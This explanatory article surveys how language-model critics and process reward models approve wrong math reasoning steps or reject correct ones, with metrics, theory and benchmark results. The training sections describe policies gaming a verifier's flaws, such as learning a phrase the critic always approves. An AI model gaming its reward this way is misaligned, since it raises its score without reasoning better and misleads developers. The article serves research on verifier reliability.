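# Leniency and rubber-stamping in language-model critics of reasoning steps

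## Critics of reasoning steps and the two ways they err

Large language models usually write out their reasoning before answering a mathematical problem. One wrong step can make everything after it wrong, so researchers also use language models to check reasoning. The model that writes the solution is called the policy, or in some papers the solver or generator. A verifier is any model that judges whether a solution, or a single step of it, is correct. A critic is a verifier that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. The same model can be both policy and verifier, judging its own work.

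Verifiers can err by approving wrong steps (leniency) or by rejecting correct ones (over-rejection). Leniency gets more attention. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it positivity bias in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* and cite earlier studies that found it in models that check their own solutions, models that check solutions from their own family, and weak verifiers that check strong policies. A developer who wants a stricter check can train a separate verifier or train the policy to verify itself, but it isn't obvious which reduces leniency more. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a step is right.

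### From a solution to a verdict

What counts as a step depends on formatting. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their policy to put each step on a new line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, used solutions from twelve different models and did not control how they were formatted. Some models left a blank line after every short phrase, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The team removed all the line breaks, had another model insert blank lines between logical units, and dropped any solution whose final answer changed during reformatting.

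The standard for a wrong step varies too. Zheng and colleagues asked their annotators to look for bad calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications, and otherwise to trust their own expertise. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad-level solutions, is stricter about missing justifications. It gives no credit for a true claim that the solution doesn't properly support. A critic that accepts a plausible but unproved claim is therefore lenient by this standard, but might not be by a looser one.

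Suppose a shop buys 6 boxes of 14 pens, gives away 9 pens and sells the rest at £2 each. The problem asks how much money the shop takes, and a policy writes:

1. Six boxes of 14 pens make 84 pens.
2. After giving away 9, the shop has 84 − 9 = 73 pens.
3. At £2 each, 73 pens bring in £146.
4. The answer is £146.

The planted error is in step 2, since 84 − 9 is 75. To get a verdict, a researcher gives the critic the problem and the numbered steps. A typical prompt, from the conference version of the *ProcessBench* benchmark (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), asks the model to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the earliest paragraph with an error, or −1 if it finds none.

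A good critic redoes the arithmetic. For step 1, it adds 60 and 24 and gets 84. For step 2, it subtracts 4 from 84 to get 80, then subtracts the other 5 to get 75, and rejects the step because the solution says 73. A rubber-stamping critique of step 2 might say, "The shop had 84 pens and gave away 9, which leaves 73, so this step is correct." This looks like a check but only restates the step, and the critic ends up approving the whole solution.

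Real critiques go wrong in this way. Zhou and colleagues examined failures of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and give an example in which a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The correct result is x + 59. The model repeated the problem's story (there were 100 bandages, someone used 25) and approved the step without recalculating. In an example of over-rejection, a solution gave a rectangle a length of 4 yards and a width of 5, and the model rejected the step over which side should count as the length, although the area is 20 square yards either way. The researchers chose both cases as representative, so the cases illustrate the two errors but not how common each is.

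### Outcome and process, scores and critiques

An outcome judgement is based only on a solution's final answer. For the pens, it compares £146 with the known answer, £150, and fails the solution without locating the mistake. A process judgement assesses each step, so the two can disagree. If the policy had made a second mistake in step 3 and written that 73 pens at £2 bring in £150, the final answer would have been right, and an outcome check would have passed a solution with two wrong steps. Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions they sampled for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Checking only the final answer is therefore a lenient test of reasoning, and more so on harder problems.

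A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives one score for the whole. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues reads the solution once and outputs, at the end of each step, a probability that the step is correct. The product of these probabilities is the solution's score, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. If the four steps about pens got 0.98, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the solution would score about 0.25.

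Turning such scores into verdicts requires a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and treats the first step that scores below it as the error. For PRMs that output scores on a scale, Zheng and colleagues instead picked the threshold that worked best on their GSM8K problems and kept it for the harder ones. A lower threshold approves more steps, so part of a PRM's leniency may come from this setting rather than from the model. Pandit and colleagues also object that PRMs measure only whether a step could still lead to a correct final answer, which isn't the same as the step being correct. This objection applies to PRMs trained on estimates of that kind, but not to the PRM of Lightman and colleagues, which learned from human labels on each step.

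PRMs come in two designs, which *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares. A discriminative PRM is a language model used as a classifier, with an extra output layer that produces a number for each step and no text. A generative PRM writes a critique and then gives its decision as a word, such as "correct" or "incorrect". The probability the model assigns to that word can serve as a score.

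*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what a written critique can add, though its verifiers ultimately judge the whole answer. In one problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution overlooks the word "each" and prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16. A discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. A generative verifier, trained to write its reasons, calculated the correct price, rejected the step and scored the solution 0.0015, averaged over many sampled critiques.

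One hand-picked success doesn't show that critiques are reliable. Khalifa and colleagues report that reasoning models prompted to verify steps, but not trained to, often reached no usable verdict. Some started solving the problem from scratch, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Changing a few words of the instruction could move the overall score by three or four points. A generative verifier can also write a critique that approves a step without checking it.

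### What developers do with the verdicts

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N solutions to the same problem and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and solved 78.2% of a representative set of competition problems this way. A verifier can also guide search by scoring unfinished solutions, so that the policy continues only the highest-scoring ones.

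Verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training makes highly scored steps more likely. *VeriGate* (2026) says that PRMs make learning more efficient, but warns that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic flaws to raise its reward without reasoning any better. Finally, a critique can go back to the policy as feedback for revision. If the critique states that step 2 should come to 75, the policy can correct the rest of the solution, whereas a rubber stamp identifies nothing to change.

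What each kind of error costs depends on the use, but all four depend on the verifier noticing wrong steps.

### Measuring leniency

Researchers describe a verifier with a few rates. Here "positive" means that a step (or a solution) is correct:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct items that the verifier approves. Whatever it lacks of 100% is over-rejection.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong items that the verifier rejects.
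- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong items that the verifier approves. This is the direct measure of leniency. When the verifier has only to approve or reject, it equals 1 − TNR.

Pandit and colleagues combine TPR and TNR in two ways. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary average, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}$$

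The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A critic with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50% has a balanced accuracy of 70% and a balanced F1 of about 64%. With a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 10%, balanced accuracy is still 55%, but balanced F1 drops to 18%. ProcessBench uses the same formula and calls it F1, and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) applies it to whole proofs instead of steps.

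Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a critic when most steps are correct. About 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K, the set of human step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, are correct, so a critic that approved every step without reading it would score 73% accuracy. Its TPR would be 100%, but its TNR and balanced F1 would both be 0. The ordinary F1 score, which combines TPR with precision (the share of approved steps that are correct), would also be misleading, because this critic would score 84%.

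The always-approving critic's 73% accuracy is measured over individual steps. In the main phase of labelling, annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so a failed solution typically contributed several correct steps and one wrong one. The researchers had also picked convincing solutions with wrong answers, and only about 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly. If it judged whole solutions, the same critic would be right about 14% of the time, while one that rejected everything would be right about 86% of the time. Accuracy can therefore hide over-rejection as well as leniency, whereas balanced F1 is 0 for both critics.

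Some verifiers come close to these extremes. In the 2025 version of ProcessBench by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic, passed all of the correct solutions in the GSM8K part but found the error in only 15.5% of the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed only 6.2% of the same correct solutions.

"Positive" can mean either that reasoning is correct or that it contains an error, which matters when comparing false positives across papers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial solution that contains an error, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a proof that contains one. In both papers, a false positive is therefore correct work that the critic rejects. Barkallah and colleagues check each proof several times, accept it only if every run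 accepts it, and note that more runs produce more false positives. If "positive" meant correct, more runs would produce fewer.

### Judging every step or finding the first error

Benchmarks test critics on two step-level tasks. In one, the critic judges every step. In the other, called first-error identification, it names the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none.

The tasks differ because nobody has a fully satisfying way to grade the steps after a mistake. Step 3 of the pen solution multiplies 73 by 2 correctly, but 73 is the wrong number. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so they ask only for the first error. Pandit and colleagues label every step and count anything derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, as a strict olympiad marker would. By their rule, steps 2, 3 and 4 are all wrong. A critic that rejected step 2 but passed the other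 two as valid arithmetic would get a TNR of 33% on this solution, although it had found the only real mistake. Some of what looks like leniency in this task may be disagreement about how to grade steps that inherit an error.

First-error identification avoids that problem but creates another. Here TPR is the share of fully correct solutions that the critic passes, and TNR is the share of wrong solutions in which it names the right step. A critic that wrongly blames step 3 for the missing pens has rejected the solution, yet it scores the same as one that approved every step. With a wrong solution, the critic can find the error, approve the solution, or point to the wrong step. The quantity 1 − TNR combines the last two outcomes, but only the approvals belong in the FPR. Zhou and colleagues separate the two outcomes as "under-critical mistake" and "inaccurate step identification", but many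 papers report only TNR or balanced F1.

The difference can be large. Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judge every step of the solutions in Hard2Verify. They scored those verdicts in two ways, by whether the solution as a whole passed and by where the first error lay. Balanced F1 was 83% on the first measure and 58% on the second. Together with the published balanced accuracies, these scores imply that the model passed about 90% of the correct solutions and rejected about 77% of the wrong ones, but located the first error in only 42% of the wrong ones. It therefore approved about 23% of the wrong solutions and rejected another 35% while pointing to the wrong step. Treating the whole 58-point shortfall in TNR as leniency would overstate leniency by a factor of about 2.5.

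## What approving a wrong step costs, in theory

The cost of leniency depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. Over many attempts, a share p·TPR will be correct and approved, and a share (1 − p)·FPR will be wrong and approved. The verifier's precision, here the correct share of approved solutions, is therefore:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

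If a policy gets 30 out of 100 solutions right, a verifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 50% approves 27 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones. Its precision is about 44%, so most of the solutions it approves are wrong, even though it approves correct solutions at nearly twice the rate of wrong ones.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the policy's accuracy from this precision and call the difference verifier gain. In the example it is 13.5 percentage points. Substituting the formula for precision gives:

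$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

A verifier that approves everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, so its gain is zero. A verifier that approves 60% of solutions at random also has zero gain, and one that approves wrong solutions more often than correct ones has a negative gain.

Verifier gain is the improvement from resampling until the verifier approves a sample, with no limit on attempts. Lu and colleagues tested it on whole solutions, using 144 pairings of policy and verifier. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement grew as they raised the limit from three to ten attempts per problem. This supports using verifier gain to rank pairings, but a correlation can't establish whether the predicted improvements are the right size.

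### Why more samples don't make up for leniency

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use the precision formula to prove a theorem about best-of-N sampling. They assume that the policy draws N independent solutions, that the verifier only approves or rejects, and that the final answer comes from an approved solution if there is one. As N grows, it becomes nearly certain that the verifier approves at least one solution, so accuracy tends towards the verifier's precision. The theorem covers two cases:

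- If the verifier never rejects a correct solution but approves some wrong ones, accuracy tends towards p / (p + (1 − p)·FPR), which is below 1.
- If the verifier never approves a wrong solution but rejects some correct ones, accuracy tends towards 1.

Agrawal and colleagues measured an FPR of 69.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open PRM, and 47.1% after retraining it with their method, PRISM. These rates are per step and the formula is for whole solutions, so using them here only illustrates how the formula behaves. If p is 0.3, the ceiling is about 38% with the higher rate and 48% with the lower one. A ceiling of 90% would require an FPR below 5%.

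A lenient verifier also reaches its ceiling quickly. With an FPR of 69.3% and no false rejections, it approves about 79% of all samples, so it has a 99% chance of approving at least one of the first three, and further samples add almost nothing. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already concluded from the same ceiling that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one by sampling more if the strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's approved solutions.

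False rejections instead increase the number of samples needed. If each sample has a 30% chance of being correct, and the verifier rejects half of the correct solutions and all of the wrong ones, ten samples give an 80% chance of at least one approval, compared with 97% for a perfect verifier. With twenty samples, the imperfect verifier reaches 96%.

However, the theorem covers each error only in isolation. When both occur, the odds that an approved solution is correct are the policy's own odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by TPR/FPR. Halving the TPR therefore lowers the ceiling as much as doubling the FPR. In the example, retraining also reduced the PRM's TPR from 95.4% to 87.3%. With those rates included, the ceilings are 37% and 44%, so the improvement is about seven points instead of nine.

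### How training amplifies over-scored steps

Reinforcement learning often combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Agrawal and colleagues apply the standard solution of this problem to single steps. The best policy under the penalty gives a step y the probability

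$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref is the original policy, r(y) is the PRM's score and β is the weight of the penalty. Because the score is in an exponent, small differences in score can become large differences in probability. Suppose the original policy writes a correct step ten times as often as a wrong one, but the PRM gives the correct step 0.6 and the wrong one 0.9. With β at 0.1, the wrong step gains a factor of e³, or about 20, and ends up twice as likely as the correct one. With β at 0.05, it ends up about 40 times as likely.

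Only the differences between scores affect the policy here. If a PRM scored every step 0.3 too high, it would look lenient at a fixed threshold, but the policy would be the same as without the offset. The policy gets worse when wrong steps score higher than the correct steps they compete with, so the FPR is only a rough guide to the damage.

Under this formula, scoring a correct step 0.3 too low changes its odds against a given wrong step as much as scoring the wrong step 0.3 too high. False approvals become worse than false rejections when the policy has several correct ways to continue. If the PRM scores one of them too low, the policy can still choose the others, but a wrong step scored too high takes probability from all of them.

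The best-of-N ceiling doesn't apply directly to training either, because training changes p. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each solution's reward with those of other solutions to the same problem. In their model, the share of wrong solutions shrinks towards zero if TPR is greater than FPR, stays the same if the two are equal, and grows if FPR is greater. A lenient verifier that still favours correct solutions would therefore slow learning without limiting final accuracy. The researchers also used artificially corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and learning reversed at the predicted point.

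This result depends on the errors being random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect verifiers and finds that random errors mostly slow training, while false approvals that the policy can learn to trigger can stall it or make it collapse. For example, if a critic approves anything that begins with a certain phrase, its FPR may be low at first because the policy rarely writes the phrase. But training rewards the phrase, so the policy uses it more and the FPR rises.

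*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on programming tasks whose tests had systematic gaps that let some wrong programs through. As the model of Rad and colleagues predicts, training didn't amplify these false approvals in any of three groups of runs. But they declined in only one group and persisted in the other two.

### From steps to whole solutions

A verifier's pass rates for whole solutions are quite different from its rates for single steps. Suppose a verifier approves a ten-step solution only if every step passes, and its errors on different steps are independent. A fully correct solution then passes with probability TPR¹⁰, and a solution with one wrong step passes with probability TPR⁹·FPR.

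The table applies this to the Qwen PRM from the earlier example and to ThinkPRM-7B, a generative PRM. Agrawal and colleagues compare the two on PRMBench, a benchmark with labelled steps, where ThinkPRM-7B is stricter. The last two rows assume p is 0.3 and that every wrong solution has exactly one wrong step.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | ThinkPRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR per step | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| FPR per step | 69.3% | 49.1% |
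| Correct solutions that pass | 62% | 16% |
| Solutions with one wrong step that pass | 45% | 9% |
| Precision of approved solutions | 37% | 42% |
| Share of all solutions approved | 50% | 11% |

The stricter PRM has the better ratio of correct to wrong approvals, but it rejects 84% of the correct work. Adding correct steps doesn't improve that ratio, because each one multiplies both pass rates by the same TPR. The ratio is therefore TPR/FPR for the single wrong step, about 1.4 for the Qwen PRM and 1.7 for ThinkPRM. Longer solutions are falsely rejected more often, and their approvals are no more informative.

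ThinkPRM's five extra points of precision help only if the developer draws enough samples per problem. If a problem with no approved solution counts as a failure, a developer drawing four samples solves about 35% of problems with the Qwen PRM and 16% with ThinkPRM. ThinkPRM solves more only from about 18 samples. If the developer submits a random rejected solution when nothing passes, ThinkPRM solves more from nine samples.

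Real verifiers' errors are unlikely to be independent from step to step. If false rejections cluster in a few unusual solutions, the share of correct solutions that pass could be well above 62%, and as high as 95.4%. Wrong solutions also often contain several wrong steps. If a wrong solution gave the Qwen PRM three independent chances to catch an error, it would pass only 24% of the time. But a critic that accepts 73 pens in one step may well accept everything that follows from 73, so the later steps would give it no new chance to catch the error.

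### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas so far assume that all problems are equally hard, but difficulty varies. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. With the measured rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

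The ceiling is also lower when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest, so that p still averages 0.3. With an FPR of 47.1%, the ceiling is 76% on the solvable half and 0% on the rest, or 38% overall. Using the average p in the formula gives 48%. Verifier gain calculated from pooled results can therefore exceed the actual gain from resampling.

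Error rates also vary with difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues let models resample programs until one passed a benchmark's original unit tests, then checked it against a much larger set of tests. As they allowed more attempts, a larger share of the passing programs were wrong. The models had solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and passing programs were more likely to be wrong on the hard tasks that remained. When the researchers set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Without such a penalty, more attempts in Iyengar's model eventually stop improving expected accuracy but don't reduce it.

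A verifier's FPR can change with the policy as well. Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more "false positives", but they use the term for the share of approved programs that are wrong (1 − precision). That share can be high even when the FPR is low, because a weak model writes so many wrong programs.

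Asking a lenient verifier again may not help, since its errors can repeat. Iyengar tested eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of one raised the true-positive rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, but raised the false-positive rate proportionally more, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure reduced false approvals and improved the results.

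Verifiers that output scores need a different formula, because best-of-N picks the highest-scoring solution instead of any approved one. Iyengar proves that with many samples, its accuracy tends towards the precision at the very top of the score range. A few wrong solutions with extremely high scores can therefore lower accuracy more than many that barely pass. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that best-of-N and resampling until approval reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation, but that one generally can't predict that accuracy from results with small budgets.

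The claim that false rejections only slow things down holds only if another sample is always available. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software, Iyengar found that filtering single attempts through a language-model verifier cut success from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct repairs, and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's proposed allocation method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

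False rejections matter most when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a verifier has an FPR of 5% and its TPR falls from 100% to 50%. On an easy problem (p = 0.9), precision barely changes, from 99.4% to 98.9%. On a hard problem (p = 0.01), it drops from 17% to 9%. Verifiers may also reject correct work more often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. In training, such rejections remove some of the few correct examples the policy could learn from. Rad and colleagues' model includes no way to recover a correct solution that the policy never samples.

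## How often wrong steps are approved in expert-labelled benchmarks

The harm from leniency depends on a verifier's TPR and FPR, and most published rates come from three mathematics benchmarks. ProcessBench contains solutions in which experts located the first error. PRMBench contains correct solutions into which a language model inserted errors, and Hard2Verify contains solutions to olympiad problems with an expert label on every step. On all three, most verifiers approve correct work much more reliably than they catch errors, but part of that gap comes from how the researchers made and labelled the wrong steps.

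### Where the wrong steps come from

The 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench answer problems from GSM8K, Omni-MATH and two sets of difficulty between them, MATH and OlympiadBench. Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. They gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who could see a reference solution. If the three disagreed about the first error, the team added up to two more annotators until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, mostly because no three annotators agreed.

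Even among the wrong Omni-MATH solutions that remained in the benchmark, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48%, compared with 80% of the correct ones. Experts evidently also find it hard to locate errors in olympiad solutions. The solutions that remained are probably the clearer cases, so critics may do worse on solutions outside the benchmark.

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions from PRM800K and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them to include particular types of error, such as a step that contradicts another or a missing necessary condition. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged more than 92% of the changes correct.

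Choosing the errors lets researchers see which types a verifier misses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 78.5 on false claims stated with great confidence but 49.0 on redundant steps. (These are PRMScores, a weighted combination of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps.) But these results may not carry over to the mistakes policies make on their own, which could be easier or harder to spot. GPT-4o is also one of the verifiers compared, so it judged errors it had written.

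For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent competitions and had three frontier models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) attempt them. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a verifier can't pass or fail a solution by remembering the final answer. Fifty-two annotators labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, marking 1,080 as correct and 780 as wrong. Each solution went through three rounds of review, and the work took over 500 hours in total.

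These errors are the closest of the three to what a critic of strong policies would face, but the benchmark is small. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct throughout, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the solution-level TPR by 2.4 points.

| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,400 solutions | 6,216 solutions, 83,456 steps | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps |
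| Source of the errors | Mistakes by open models | GPT-4o, on instruction | Mistakes by frontier models |
| Check on the labels | Agreement of three experts | Volunteers, on 10% of solutions | Three rounds of expert review |
| Steps after the first error | No label | Mostly count as correct | Wrong if they depend on the error |

### Missed errors on harder problems

The same verifier performs quite differently on the easiest and hardest problems in ProcessBench. The table shows results from Zheng and colleagues on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and olympiad problems (Omni-MATH). As in all first-error tasks, a rejection counts towards the TNR only if the verifier identified the first wrong step. The first four verifiers are general language models prompted as critics, and the last two are discriminative PRMs.

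| | GSM8K TPR | GSM8K TNR | Omni-MATH TPR | Omni-MATH TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.9% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.3% | 81.6% | 68.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 70.0% | 65.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.9% | 72.5% | 90.5% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 95.3% | 53.1% | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 82.9% | 61.8% | 41.9% | 14.0% |

Every verifier in the table finds fewer errors on the harder problems, but not all of them become more lenient. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, still passes nine in ten correct solutions while its TNR drops by 44 points, as we would expect from a more lenient verifier. Skywork-PRM-7B misses more errors but also rejects most correct solutions, so it has become unreliable rather than more lenient. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from the Qwen team, fall in between.

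Combining several runs can account for part of the measured leniency. The open critics were scored on their most common answer across eight runs. Under this method, Meta-Llama-3-70B, an older model, passed 92.0% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and found 12.0% of the first errors. In a single run, it passed 41.6% of the correct solutions and found 20.9% of the first errors.

One likely reason is that approvals all count towards the same answer, while rejections can be split across different steps. If three runs find no error, two place the error at step 2, two at step 4 and one at step 5, the vote approves the solution even though five of the eight runs rejected it. Voting doesn't always have this effect, since it raised both rates for QwQ-32B-Preview on all four problem sets.

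### Rates for single steps on PRMBench

PRMBench labels every step, so its TNR measures approval and rejection directly, without requiring the verifier to find the first error. Agrawal and colleagues collected the rates for several PRMs and GPT-4o. The balanced scores below are calculated from those rates.

| | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% | 34.7% |
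| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 46.4% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% | 61.2% |

ReasonEval-7B and the Qwen model, both discriminative PRMs, approve 79% and 69% of the wrong steps, respectively. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, which Song and colleagues tested, approves 87%. GenPRM-7B writes a critique first, like ThinkPRM-7B, but it is too strict and rejects almost half of the correct steps.

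GenPRM and the Qwen PRM have nearly the same balanced accuracy, so they may separate correct from wrong steps about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they approve a step. But GenPRM's approvals are more informative, because it is 2.0 times as likely to approve a correct step as a wrong one, compared with 1.4 times for the Qwen PRM.

Some of the false approvals on PRMBench are debatable, because the benchmark counts redundant steps as errors even when they are true. A PRM that judges only correctness would approve those steps. Redundant or circular steps make up roughly 28% of the wrong steps, based on the published averages. Agrawal and colleagues count 9,109 approvals by the Qwen PRM among about 13,100 wrong steps. Even if it approved every redundant or circular step, it must also have approved at least 57% of the other wrong steps, so the labelling can't explain most of its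 leniency.

The labels of later steps could also distort the TPR. An average PRMBench solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first error comes around step 8. About five steps follow it, and only about one of them is labelled wrong. A critic that rejected everything after the first error would therefore reject about four steps per solution that are labelled correct. Its TPR would be about 65%, even if it found every first error and accepted every step before it. GenPRM's low TPR may partly reflect this kind of disagreement with the labels.

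How often a PRM rejects correct solutions or misses errors also depends on the threshold for approving a step, but a better threshold doesn't always help it catch more errors. Zheng and colleagues first set the Skywork PRMs' thresholds on GSM8K, then tried the best threshold for each problem set. On Omni-MATH, this raised the share of correct solutions that Skywork-PRM-7B passed from 41.9% to 58.1%, but the share of wrong solutions in which it found the first error only rose from 14.0% to 14.4%.

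It isn't clear how well these rates predict a PRM's usefulness. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose the best of eight solutions, and found almost no correlation between their accuracy at this task and their PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score but chose correct answers more often than five of the other six. However, the seven PRMs' accuracies were within 2.4 points of each other, so there was little difference to predict. A PRM that scores everything too high can also rank solutions well.

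### Critics that approve nearly every step

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on Hard2Verify, 23 of them language models prompted as critics and the other six PRMs. The verifiers judged every step and, in a separate error-identification task, identified the first wrong step. The researchers also used the step-level verdicts to judge whole solutions, passing a solution only if every step passed.

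The main results list only balanced accuracy and balanced F1, but together these determine the two underlying rates. Call balanced accuracy A and balanced F1 F. The sum of TPR and TNR is 2A, and their product is A·F, so the two rates are

$$A \pm \sqrt{A\,(A - F)}$$

Llama-3.3-70B has a step-level balanced accuracy of 54.28 and a balanced F1 of 18.37, which imply a true positive rate (TPR, the share of correct steps accepted) of about 98% and a true negative rate (TNR, the share of wrong steps rejected) of about 10%. GPT-5 scores 86.53 and 85.83, which imply a TPR of about 94% and a TNR of about 79%. Llama-3.3-70B therefore approves about 90% of wrong steps, and GPT-5 about 21%. Swapping TPR and TNR would leave both scores unchanged, but the full results from Pandit and colleagues confirm that the higher rate is the TPR for both models. They also report that the TNR of weaker critics falls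 towards 0 while their TPR rises towards 1.

Llama-3.3-70B approved about 1,063 of the 1,080 correct steps, but also about 701 of the 780 wrong ones. 60% of the steps it approved were correct, compared with 58% of all steps in the benchmark, so a developer learns almost nothing from its approval. Of the steps GPT-5 approved, 86% were correct.

The next table gives the FPR instead of the TNR, so the third and fifth columns show leniency directly. The last column comes from the error-identification task.

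| | TPR, steps | FPR, steps | TPR, solutions | FPR, solutions | First errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 85.7% | 6.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 21.4% | 81.0% | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 20.3% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 97.6% | 41.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 62.4% | 97.6% | 42.4% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 85.9% | 97.6% | 79.7% | 12.0% |
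| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 89.9% | 97.6% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 77.9% | 55.6% | 22.0% | 28.0% |

The 23 critics approved between 84% and 98% of correct steps (TPR) and rejected between 10% and 79% of wrong ones (TNR). Strong critics therefore differ from weak ones almost entirely in how many wrong steps they catch. Sixteen critics and all six PRMs approved more than half of the wrong steps. A few verifiers approved wrong steps more often than correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, approved 87% of the wrong steps and 84% of the correct ones.

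Pandit and colleagues note that the ranking of critics roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a critic may need some minimum of that ability. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this pattern, as it was the weakest of the three policies, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and is a much more lenient critic than the other two. But the researchers relied on an approximate ordering of models and did not vary solving ability by itself, so something else about the stronger models might explain the pattern.

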